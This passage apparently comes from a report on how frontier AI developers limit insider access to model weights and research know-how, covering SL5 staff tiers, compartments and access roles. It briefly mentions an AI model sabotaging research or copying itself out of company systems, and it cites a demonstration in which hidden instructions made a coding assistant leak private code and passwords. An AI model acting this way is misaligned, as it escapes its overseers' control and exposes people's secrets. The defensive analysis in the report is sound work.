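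The defenders' best evidence is the footnote's wording, which classifies insiders by their access to systems and doesn't mention who employs them. A technician who services the servers seems to fit. But if the definition includes such technicians, every new hosting partner adds people to the excluded group whom Anthropic doesn't hire, screen or supervise. Anthropic would become more exposed while still keeping its promise. A defender could avoid this by counting only people authorized to access the weights. But then a technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to read the weights is not a sophisticated insider, and the promise again covers the threat the critics describe.

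Even if the critics are right about the definition, Anthropic may not have broken its commitment. It promised to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts," so the answer also depends on how hard the theft would be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the critics some support. It notes that commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks, which means manufacturers don't claim that the chips' security features will hold against someone who can take the hardware apart. This doesn't show that a team could do so in a working data center without getting caught. Outsiders can't settle the point because little is public about how Anthropic's partners guard these particular machines. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute over the definition by stating whether "insider" includes people who work for its partners.

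### OpenAI's list of protections

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and European Union rules on frontier models, describes protections without naming the attackers they should stop. It has no equivalent of the basic and sophisticated insider categories and doesn't claim to meet any of RAND's levels.

OpenAI's protections overlap with Anthropic's. OpenAI says it guards unreleased weights (presumably those it hasn't published for download) with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorized staff can use the interfaces to those weights, and the company limits the rate of access and reviews permissions regularly. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity inside the company, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict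 outgoing traffic by default.

OpenAI says that it uses detailed logging to protect the weights, but that the granting of access to the interfaces "may be monitored and logged," so it may not always be. It doesn't say how often it conducts its regular reviews, how many people can approve access to the weights, or how many can request it. The company calls its list of controls non-exhaustive, so it may have others.

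The lack of a named attacker matters most after something goes wrong. If a salesperson with no access to the relevant systems had stolen Claude Opus 4's weights, Anthropic would have had to explain how that fitted with its claim to be highly protected against basic insiders. It could have responded to a theft by a researcher with approved access by pointing out that the claim excluded such insiders. OpenAI has made no comparable claim that either theft would contradict. An employee with the right permissions might still get the weights out even if every control on OpenAI's list were in place and working as described. Readers can check, at least in principle, whether OpenAI has multi-party approval, but OpenAI has stated no goal that would let them judge whether it is enough.

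On the other hand, a company that names the attackers it defends against can later narrow the list. Critics could object to Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders because it was written down. OpenAI might be able to worry less about trusted researchers without changing its framework.

### The SL5 Standard

The strictest published rules for staff are in a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The group wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's top security level within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first version, dated March 2026, as a supplement to NIST's catalog of controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. The task force thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing, but notes that they don't necessarily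 endorse the result.

The standard's main example is a company close to automating AI research with its own models, which hostile states are expected to want badly. The standard covers model weights as well as research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It also includes, as a form of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, though this version has no controls aimed specifically at that threat.

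#### Where people can work with the weights

The weights sit in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, isolated areas of a network that itself has no outside connection. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher who wants to study a model's internals has to submit a program, which must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. Besides restricting who has access, this design removes most of what a trusted person could do with it.

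Researchers can experiment on the wider SL5 network, outside the enclaves. That network allows code that hasn't had full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with limited privileges.

Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the highest of five staff tiers. Thiergart and colleagues' reason is that a private company can't vet its employees well enough to rely on any single one when defending against a capable state.

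#### Five tiers of staff

The tiers, called Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), run from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the model weights at SenL-5. The company assigns a level to every position and reviews the assignments at least once a year.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the access agreement includes |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
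| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; more monitoring than the tiers below | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acknowledgment of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

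The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues would have the company repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The tiers differ much more in how deep the checks go and how closely the company watches people between screenings.

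Agreements that limit second jobs and require employees to report foreign contacts would have been relevant to Ding, who appeared in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company while he was still employed at Google. But a reporting requirement relies on the employee to tell the truth, and Ding had a colleague scan his badge to hide where he was. His case suggests that, for someone willing to deceive the company, the requirement mostly gives the company clear grounds to act once it has learned the facts some other way.

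#### How many people need the top clearance

The rules for buildings create a problem for least privilege. Thiergart and colleagues require any system that can reach protected information over the network to be inside a Red Zone, a hardened facility modeled on those that US intelligence agencies use for classified work. SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but everyone else, including people cleared to SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 colleague beside them throughout. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

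Red Zones include server halls and also offices from which researchers use the SL5 network, and the draft mentions San Francisco as a possible location. Even a researcher who never touches the weights would therefore need either the clearance designed for weight custodians or a permanent escort. In an office of 200 such researchers, with one escort for every five, the company would need 40 SenL-5 staff to accompany them. It would be cheaper to clear most of the researchers to SenL-5. But if that clearance also made them eligible to act as custodians, the company would have enlarged the group that RAND says to shrink. It could avoid this by treating the clearance as permission to enter the building and granting access to the weights separately, which would also follow the principle of least privilege.

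A later version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) may ease the problem, judging by a copy marked as updated on June 4 and hosted outside the group's own website. Its screening rule, in the Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller group than everyone who works in a Red Zone, and calls for vetting in proportion to that access. This would help only if the rule on entering Red Zones changed too.

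#### Whether a private company can vet its own staff

The March draft left open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5, and said that developers might need government help. The June text sets out two routes. Under the first, the government investigates and clears the staff. The SL5 Task Force considers this the strongest assurance, but it may require new legal authority. Under the second, the developer uses the SenL tiers on its own, ideally with information from the government. The task force describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research.

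A candidate placed by an intelligence service is hard to screen out. She will have a clean criminal record and good references, because the service will have chosen her for them or supplied them. Information held by another intelligence service might expose her, but an AI company has no right to see it. More interviews would probably catch some people with money troubles or an exaggerated résumé, but it is much less clear that they would catch her. Protection at this level therefore depends heavily on the two-person rule and the limits on copying.

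Thiergart and colleagues list other unsolved problems. They don't yet know how to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a significant gap because the industry recruits worldwide. They question whether employers can carry out the monitoring at all in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. They would also have the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility meets the standard, and they ask whether that certificate would mean much compared with a government's.

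## Classifying sensitive assets and deciding who needs to know

Once a developer has chosen which attackers to defend against, it has to decide what each employee may see. Asset classification means listing what the company holds and grading each item by the harm its loss would do. Need-to-know is least privilege applied to information. An employee sees a project's secrets only if her own work requires them. Classification is mostly clerical, but need-to-know changes how researchers talk to each other and causes most of the disagreement.

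### From an inventory to access rules

Classifying sensitive assets starts with finding every copy. For model weights, this largely means searching storage systems for very large files, including old checkpoints. Know-how is harder to find. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists places where it collects outside the official code repository: researchers' own notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned branches of code, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications. Microsoft (2026) points to another place, the caches (temporary stores) in which AI systems replicate sensitive data. A search for files may miss these.

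Each asset then needs a named owner who knows what it is for and who uses it. Without one, nobody may be able to tell a reviewer a year later why 40 people can open a storage bucket. But owners have their own interests. A team lead, for example, may classify her project too low to spare her colleagues paperwork. The UK Government's *Guidance 1.5*, written for security advisers, recommends a procedure for escalating classification decisions when the risk exceeds what the local team may accept.

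The owner or a security team next assigns a sensitivity tier. *Sensitive Data and Processing*, from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, rates impact on a four-step scale from minor to critical. Data has low sensitivity if its loss or alteration would have only minor impacts. One significant or serious impact makes it sensitive, and a likely critical impact makes it highly sensitive. Because the worst impact sets the grade, unreleased weights belong in the top tier for what a thief could do with them, even though their theft would leave every service running.

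When staff use one asset to make another, the new asset's tier also has to reflect the sensitivity of the original. AWS's *Scoping Matrix* advises customers who train a model to classify it at the highest sensitivity of any data used in training, and to let only people authorized for that level run it. By that rule, an AI developer that trains an internal coding model on its whole codebase would have to classify the model at the level of the most secret file in the codebase. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so it makes little sense to classify a model below the methods a thief could recover from it.

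A tier only has an effect if it determines how people handle the asset. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels* run from 0 to 5+, and staff can tell from the label how to store and share the data. A hypothetical AI developer might use the following four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Who may have access | Where it may be kept or run | What the company logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
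| Public | Published papers, released code | Anyone | Anywhere | Changes to the official copy |
| Internal | Ordinary product code | All staff | Company laptops and servers | Logins and bulk downloads |
| Restricted | Unpublished training methods | Named project members | The project's own repository and cluster | Every file opened |
| Critical | Unreleased weights and the keys that decrypt them | A short list of custodians, two at a time | Isolated servers | Every request, approval and command |

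If access depends only on the "restricted" tier, everyone cleared for one restricted project can read all the others. The table avoids this by limiting access to each project's named members, so somebody has to keep a separate list for each project.

### SenL as an asset scheme

SenL, the set of Sensitivity Levels that accompanies the SL5 Standard, is the most developed public attempt at such a scheme for AI developers. Public descriptions differ on whether the levels apply to assets or positions. On Hacker News, luiscosio, whose username matches the name of one of the standard's authors, called SenL "a practical clearance system for AI assets." In this description, a developer labels its weights, training data, evaluation sets, agent tools and deployment settings. The label determines who has access, where the asset can run, what the company logs, and whether two people must act together.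 Thiergart and colleagues instead assign the levels to positions, based on what each job gives access to.

The two versions fit together if a company labels its assets first, then sets each position's level by the assets the job requires. The labels need to come first because an asset's sensitivity can change while the job stays the same. The standard's strictest rules protect "covered models," which are those that pass capability thresholds the developer has set. Suppose 60 researchers with mid-level clearance are training a model, and a test in the tenth week shows that it has crossed a threshold. The model now needs custodians with the highest clearance, which the researchers lack. Thiergart and colleagues require new screening when someone's role requires a higher level, and allow provisional access in the meantime if other safeguards compensate. A developer could avoid having to rescreen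 staff mid-training by labeling a model at the start according to the capabilities it expects the model to have.

The standard also counts the data that goes into a covered model and the text the model produces as assets, which a typical inventory would not. An attacker could poison the data, and a rival could use the text to train an imitation of the model. Under the standard, a researcher's folder of saved conversations with an unreleased model would need a label.

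According to Thiergart and colleagues, even the construction rules for a building depend on whether the developer wants to protect only weights and encryption keys or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of algorithmic know-how.

### Why know-how can't be locked away like weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that isolating algorithmic insights completely in the same way is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

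Research insights are harder to contain than model weights, partly because they are much smaller. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from its most secure servers so that stealing a two-terabyte model would take a year, the limit would be about 63 kilobytes per second. A 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would still get out in a third of a second. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the field's most valuable ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

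Insights also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who wrote it. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to describe the recipe, and blocking one route leaves the others open. The study therefore doesn't match particular controls to particular kinds of insight.

Insights such as training methods are worth stealing because they can improve every model the thief builds afterward, while stolen weights provide one working model. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year from the same hardware. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to use these insights, so they are worth much more to a rival laboratory than to a criminal gang, unless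 the gang can find a buyer.

#### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The study counts 44 attack vectors, or methods of getting at insights, in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are:

- spying from outside the building;
- spying from inside it, for example with a hidden microphone;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen;
- learning from former employees what they know;
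- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation toward secrets without the employee noticing;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information when it meets a trigger.

Four of the six would be of little direct use for stealing model weights, because nobody can photograph terabytes of data through a window or get them from a colleague in conversation.

The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and working through former employees. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Workshop participants were most concerned about human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people.

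These ratings are informed judgments from a small group. Twenty experts took part, half of them without attending in person. Three specialized in human intelligence attacks, which may have made that threat more prominent. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how an insight might leak than how much preventing the leak would hinder researchers' work.

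### Five levels of compartments

Since a developer can't put its insights in one place, it can either protect each place better or reduce how much anyone could learn from any one of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made compartmentalization their organizing principle because it reduces what each place can reveal. A compartment is a body of work closed to everyone outside a named group. It limits how many devices hold the material and how many people know all of it, and it helps against both a bribed employee and a hijacked laptop.

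Suppose a developer has 600 technical staff working on 12 projects, with 50 people on each. If everyone can read everything, one hijacked account exposes all 12 projects, whereas strict compartments limit the exposure to one. But the projects' work eventually has to be combined, so suppose ten senior people have access to every compartment. A randomly chosen account still exposes only about 1.2 projects on average, but an attacker who can identify those ten will target them and get all 12. Much of the protection therefore depends on how few such people there are and how well the company guards them.

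The five insight security levels (ISLs) are designed for the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. They differ most in how strictly they separate one project from another.

| Level | How the developer separates projects | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal separation | Private AI instances for internal testing; intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training; structured exit procedures |
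| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, their own nondisclosure agreements and automatic enforcement | No personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, and independent assessors test each one | Remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

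The biggest practical change comes between ISL2 and ISL3. At ISL2, employees follow need-to-know by habit, and one who ignores it may still be able to open the file. At ISL3, the company defines its compartments in writing, and its permission system blocks anyone who isn't on a compartment's access list. According to the study, staff are likely to notice the constraints at this level, though companies in defense contracting and other regulated industries already work under similar ones. At ISL4, the operating system keeps compartments apart, so even an administrator in one can't read files in another.

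ISL5 rules out the ten senior people in the example, at least for the most sensitive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A company that followed the rule might protect each part of its next model very well but have nobody who understood how the parts worked together.

A developer can protect different assets at different levels. It could defend its weights at level 4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also let each organization decide which insights deserve protection.

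### OpenAI's restrictions and its shared repository

OpenAI's internal limits on access to information have received more press coverage than any other developer's. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had begun restricting access to sensitive work project by project, under a policy called information tenting. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before discussing it in shared office space.

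Limiting what employees may discuss with a colleague does little if that colleague can read the project's code. According to the 2026 Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They attributed this to OpenAI's use of one shared repository, or monorepo, for most of its code. They also said OpenAI used to keep many of its research documents on GitHub and Slack.

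OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, or the critical details of its models, or their weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts are partly compatible, since "many projects" can be visible in the shared repository while "much of" the most sensitive work is elsewhere. The remaining dispute is over how much an outsider could learn from the part that most engineers can read. Even if a model's code is stored separately, shared programs that launch training runs or process data can reveal how the company trains its models. Reuters' sources are unnamed, and OpenAI has a stock market listing to protect. OpenAI hasn't published how many employees can read the code behind each unreleased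 model, which would settle most of the question.

The worry predates the recent incidents. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns internally before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab," arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the messaging intrusion that year. Reuters also reports that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. That is a large commitment, but it is unclear how many of them worked on dividing up access.

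### What compartments cost

AI companies have reasons to give staff broad read access. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture, both to attract employees and to encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Many researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and some would presumably prefer an employer that lets them continue.

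Openness also prevents repeated work. Experts at RAND's workshop counted knowing what doesn't work as part of an algorithmic insight, and access restrictions can easily hide failed experiments because nobody publishes them. If a team of ten spends three weeks on an idea that a team in another compartment has already tried and dropped, the company loses 30 person-weeks plus the computing time. Managers may never find out, so this loss is easy to underestimate. In a close race, the delay can matter more to them than security. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

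Strict need-to-know rules may hinder safety staff more than most other employees. A researcher who studies deceptive behavior in models might notice a worrying change in another team's training code, but only if she can read it. She also can't justify a request for access by citing a problem she hasn't seen yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, but employees can only report what they know about. This argument rests more on plausibility than on documented cases. A company could address much of the concern by giving a few safety reviewers access to every compartment, but those reviewers would then be among attackers' most valuable targets. ISL5 would also bar them from having access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

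But openness has become riskier because AI tools can read so much. According to Reuters, the density and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An engineer reading a thousand lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read a repository of ten million lines. At about ten tokens per line and half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper bound RAND gave in 2024 for the cost of running a model, an AI system could read it once for about $500. A thief would need several passes and some expertise to recognize what mattered, but the volume of code no longer offers much protection.

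Employees can use the same tools, as prosecutors say Alfozan did to find out about executives' meetings. An assistant that shows each person only what she is entitled to open still makes broad entitlements more dangerous, because she no longer has to know where to look. The danger is greater when the assistant has wider access than its user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant connected to the whole codebase can suggest code from compartments the user isn't allowed into. They cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted hidden instructions that made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private repositories. Microsoft describes the general problem as a flattening of boundaries between contexts, which makes sensitivity labels hard to enforce. Under the RAND scheme, a developer would start controlling the use of its insights as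 training data at ISL2. At ISL4, it would also ban code assistants that don't run locally.

The experts at RAND's workshop mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong measures would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense at a given company.

The new search tools are a strong argument against letting every engineer read every project, but a much weaker one for dividing the whole company into sealed groups, because most of what it knows isn't worth the trouble. Two properties from the RAND study help identify what is worth restricting, namely how long an insight will stay valuable and how easily someone could apply it to other models. A method that rivals will probably discover within weeks hardly justifies a compartment, while one that could improve every model for years probably does. The owner should also set a date to reconsider each compartment,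 because once a competitor has published the technique, the restriction only slows down the company's own researchers.

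## Defining standard roles and keeping them small

A compartment protects a project only if the permission system correctly records who belongs to the project. A company of 30 people can keep that record by hand, but a company of 1,000 needs standard roles. The more permissions those roles include, the more access people hold without using it. Roles tend to grow because people report missing access much more readily than excess access.

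### Building the roles

The design starts with a baseline, the access every employee gets when hired. Email, payroll forms and general company documents belong in it. An attacker who takes over any account gets the whole baseline, so the company should include only what it could bear to lose if its most careless employee's account were compromised. OpenAI's all-staff Slack channels were in effect part of its baseline in 2023, and an intruder found details of its technology there. Executives' calendars are also easy to leave in the baseline, although few employees need to know whom the executives are meeting.

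Each job function, such as research, infrastructure or model evaluation, has one role on top of the baseline. The company can define that role by analysing what access the job needs or by looking at what access people in that job have used. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management, Kern (2026) calls the first approach policy engineering and the second policy mining, and notes that hybrids exist.

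Suppose 50 people evaluate models and hold 200 different entitlements between them. According to the logs, at least 40 of them used the same 35 entitlements in the past 90 days. Those 35 are a sensible first draft of the evaluator role, and people can request the rest when they need them. The cutoff matters a lot because adding an entitlement that only ten evaluators use would give 40 people access they don't need, compared with ten people for an entitlement that 40 use.

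Logs record what people did, which may differ from what their job required. If evaluators routinely browse other teams' training code, a role built from the logs alone would authorize it. Someone who runs the function therefore has to review the draft role, remove access the job doesn't require, and add access for annual tasks that don't appear in a 90-day window of logs.

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) warn in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that working out a role structure could take many months. They also point out that role-based control assumes people change jobs quickly while the permissions a job needs change slowly. The second assumption is doubtful at an AI developer, where a research team may switch to a new cluster or set of tools within weeks.

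A function role covers the kind of work an employee does but not which project she does it on. The company can record her projects and sensitivity tier as attributes, and label each file or storage bucket with a project and a tier. The system then allows a request if her role includes the action, she belongs to the asset's project, and her tier is high enough. When she joins a project, one change to its member list gives her access to everything she needs there.

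To enforce separation of duties, the company should list the combinations of access that no one may hold together, for example:

- administering the permission system and deleting its logs;
- requesting access to a model and approving that same request;
- writing a change to the training code and accepting it without a colleague;
- editing a restricted project's member list and holding a function role that could use its files.

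Having fewer roles makes these conflicts easier to find. Five function roles form ten pairs, which a security team can discuss in an afternoon, while 180 roles form 16,110 pairs. The check also has to cover individual entitlements, since a one-off exception could give an administrator the power to delete logs even if their role is acceptable.

Exceptions are unavoidable in research. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's model-training systems, calls exceptions vital in some cases, provided that other safeguards compensate for them. Each exception needs an expiry date and an owner responsible for the asset, because the person who requested access has good reason to keep it. A company that grants 50 exceptions a month has 600 after a year if none expire, but about 50 at any time if each expires after 30 days. Expiry dates work only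 if owners think about each renewal, because renewing everything with one click makes the exceptions permanent.

Exceptions also show where a role is wrong. If 30 of the 50 evaluators keep asking for the same entitlement, it belongs in their role. The company should also remove any entitlement whose use has fallen below the cutoff. This is less likely to happen because nobody files a request to remove one.

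### Contractors and outside evaluators

Contractors can usually hold the same function roles as employees, with a narrower baseline and an end date that matches their contract. A NIST rule reproduced in *AC-6 Least Privilege* prohibits privileged access by anyone who isn't an "organizational user." But contractors and guest researchers count as organizational users if the organization gives them a status equivalent to an employee's, so how much the rule restricts a developer depends on the developer's own policy for granting that status.

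Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, may need unusually deep access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the UK defense think tank RUSI, uses three access levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. The middle level adds capabilities such as fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data. At the highest, the evaluator has full access to the weights, architecture and training data, which is more than most of the developer's own staff should have.

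These levels could serve as ready-made roles, each limited to one model and ending with the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues list access persistence among seven categories of security risk, and time-bound access among the principles behind their controls. A fixed end date matters more for evaluators than for employees, because the company's personnel department won't notice when an outsider finishes her work.

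### 180 roles or 20 attribute values

Suppose a developer has 12 projects, five job functions and three sensitivity tiers above public. If access depends on roles alone, every combination may need its own role, such as "researcher, project 7, restricted," for a total of 12 × 5 × 3 = 180 roles. If access depends on attributes, the company maintains 12 + 5 + 3 = 20 values and a few rules that combine them. A thirteenth project would require as many as 15 new roles in the first design and one new value in the second.

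Kuhn and colleagues call this growth a "role explosion" and say it can produce thousands of roles in a large organization. Following good practice can contribute to it, since NIST's *Least Privilege* has organizations consider creating additional roles where least privilege requires them. If each of the 1,000 employees held one of the 180 roles, the average role would have fewer than six members, and the company would be close to granting access person by person again. Staff would also struggle to tell similar roles apart. Someone who can't find the narrow role she needs will probably ask for a broad one she knows will work.

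The attribute design is harder to audit than the role design. To find out who can open project 7's restricted files, an auditor can read the member lists of a few roles, but with attributes she has to run the rules against every employee. Kuhn and colleagues warn that she may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them, which can make it impossible to determine how much risk a given position carries.

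That warning is less serious than it was in 2010, at least for a company of this size, because a computer can quickly run the five million tests needed to check 1,000 employees against 5,000 assets. But if a rule refers to the time of day or the employee's device, no single list of people with access exists, and the auditor can only ask who would have it under certain conditions. The result also depends on the attributes being correct, so the auditor has to check who can edit a project's member list as well as who is on it.

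| | 180 roles | 20 attribute values |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a project | Up to 15 new roles | One new value and a member list |
| Letting a researcher into a second project | One more role for her | One more value on her record |
| Finding out who can open a file | Read the member lists | Run the rules for every employee |
| Effect of one mistake | Usually a few people on one project | A wrong rule can affect all 12 projects |
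| What tends to go wrong over time | Near-duplicate roles that nobody deletes | Outdated attributes |

Kuhn and colleagues prefer to combine roles with attribute rules. An employee's role sets the most permissions she can have, and the rules can only remove some of them. Kuhn and colleagues suggest using roles for stable facts, such as someone's position, and rules for facts that change. In their example, ten yes-or-no attributes could require up to 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules if only one method is used. If four of the attributes are stable and six change, the combined design needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules.

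The invented developer could have five function roles, with rules that limit access by project and tier. The auditor could then see the most a researcher could do by reading the researcher role. But that role would have to include all 12 projects to serve every researcher, and only the rules would keep each researcher to her own. If somebody disabled or bypassed the rules, every researcher could read everything in all 12.

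For critical assets such as model weights, a short list of custodians is safer than a general rule, and an auditor can read it in a minute. Such a list would be unmanageable for thousands of ordinary files, but there should be few critical assets. Separate controls set the approvals and time limits that apply when custodians open the weights.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI has published more about its system for granting roles than other developers have, but the main description dates from June 2024. It covers AccessManager, a service the company built to handle access requests inside its research environment. OpenAI called the description a snapshot and expected the security features to change, so it is best read as a record of the system at that time.

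AccessManager sent each request to approvers named in a policy, which could be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed it, and access to storage containing model weights required more than one approver.

Unusually, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest roles. An employee searched for the resource she wanted, and the model proposed roles that would give access to it. OpenAI reasoned that pointing people to more specific roles would reduce reliance on "broad, generic, and over-permissive" ones. The model could not grant access itself. A human was involved when the employee requested the role, and again during multi-party approval if the role's policy required it.

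This is a sensible use for a language model, because matching a vague request to one of several hundred badly named roles is largely a search problem. But an employee who will notice if the suggested role is too narrow has no reason to object if it is too broad, and an approver would need to know what else the role includes to spot the excess. The model also can't recommend a narrow role that nobody has created. OpenAI published no error rates and no figures on whether roles became smaller, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

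Later evidence comes mainly from job postings. In an undated posting, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, OpenAI seeks someone to "scale Access Manager" for people and AI agents. It wants routine access to be automatic and sensitive access to be time-limited and dependent on context. The manager would also build a catalog of resources and an access graph, a map of who can reach what, so that access decisions account for attributes such as an asset's owner, sensitivity, environment and usage. This suggests that OpenAI is moving toward access based on both roles and attributes.

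Another task in the posting is to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access." This implies that OpenAI still had broad standing privilege when it wrote the posting, which would fit Reuters' report that anyone with access to its shared code could see details of many projects. But the posting doesn't show how widespread the problem was or whether OpenAI has fixed it since. It also doesn't mention role suggestions from a language model, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them.

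Using several cloud providers has made the work harder. OpenAI built the research environment it described in 2024 on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, another undated posting, calls for controls that stay consistent across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company was still hiring for this work on May 15, 2026, according to a job board's date for a similar posting, *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* (2026). Each cloud has its own list of permissions, so "researcher" can easily come to mean slightly different things in each. Kuhn and colleagues had identified this limit of role-based control, which needs either a single administration or the same definitions everywhere.

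### How much access goes unused

No published study measures how many of their entitlements an AI developer's staff use. The best recent measurements are of software permissions. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud, each made up of one or more small functions that run on demand. They built a tool that reads an application's code, works out which permissions it needs, and compares them with those its developers granted.

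Nearly 48 percent of the applications had permissions they didn't need. Applications held about 419 permissions on average and needed fewer than two, but these averages don't describe a typical application, since about half had no excess. The worst cases came largely from wildcards, entries that grant a whole family of permissions at once. For example, a single wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service grants 106 actions.

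The study's measure of excess privilege was about 96 where all of an application's functions shared one policy, compared with 3.6 where each function had its own. In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions, though each needed only one, so a function that only had to list tasks could also delete them. A broad staff role has the same flaw because it must include every permission that any member needs.

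The study also describes how a role can gain permissions without its users doing anything. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy used by its support service. It had meant to allow access only to the files' metadata. A developer that relies on a cloud provider's ready-made roles should therefore check them for changes.

These numbers don't apply to people. The applications came from public code repositories, whose developers may be less careful than a company's security team, and a program's needs are easier to determine from its code than a researcher's are from her job title. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists to estimate what share of staff permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. Most of the specialists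 were consultants, and none was describing an AI developer in particular.

### What an access review has to cover

An access review is supposed to find this excess. Two of NIST's controls call for such reviews, with different requirements. Reviews under control AC-2 check whether each account follows the organization's account management rules. According to the website Open Security Architecture, the fifth revision of NIST's catalog added requirements that organizations set criteria for belonging to a role and notify account managers when someone transfers or their need-to-know changes. With these criteria, a reviewer can do more than judge whether a person's role seems about right.

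NIST's AC-6(7), *Review of User Privileges*, requires organizations to check periodically whether people still need the privileges their accounts have. The organization chooses which groups of users to review, so a developer could meet the requirement by reviewing only its administrators and leaving out hundreds of researchers.

Companies also use access reviews to catch problems that other processes missed. Under its published *Access Review Procedure*, the software company GitLab uses reviews to find dormant accounts and to confirm that people who changed roles haven't kept access they no longer need.

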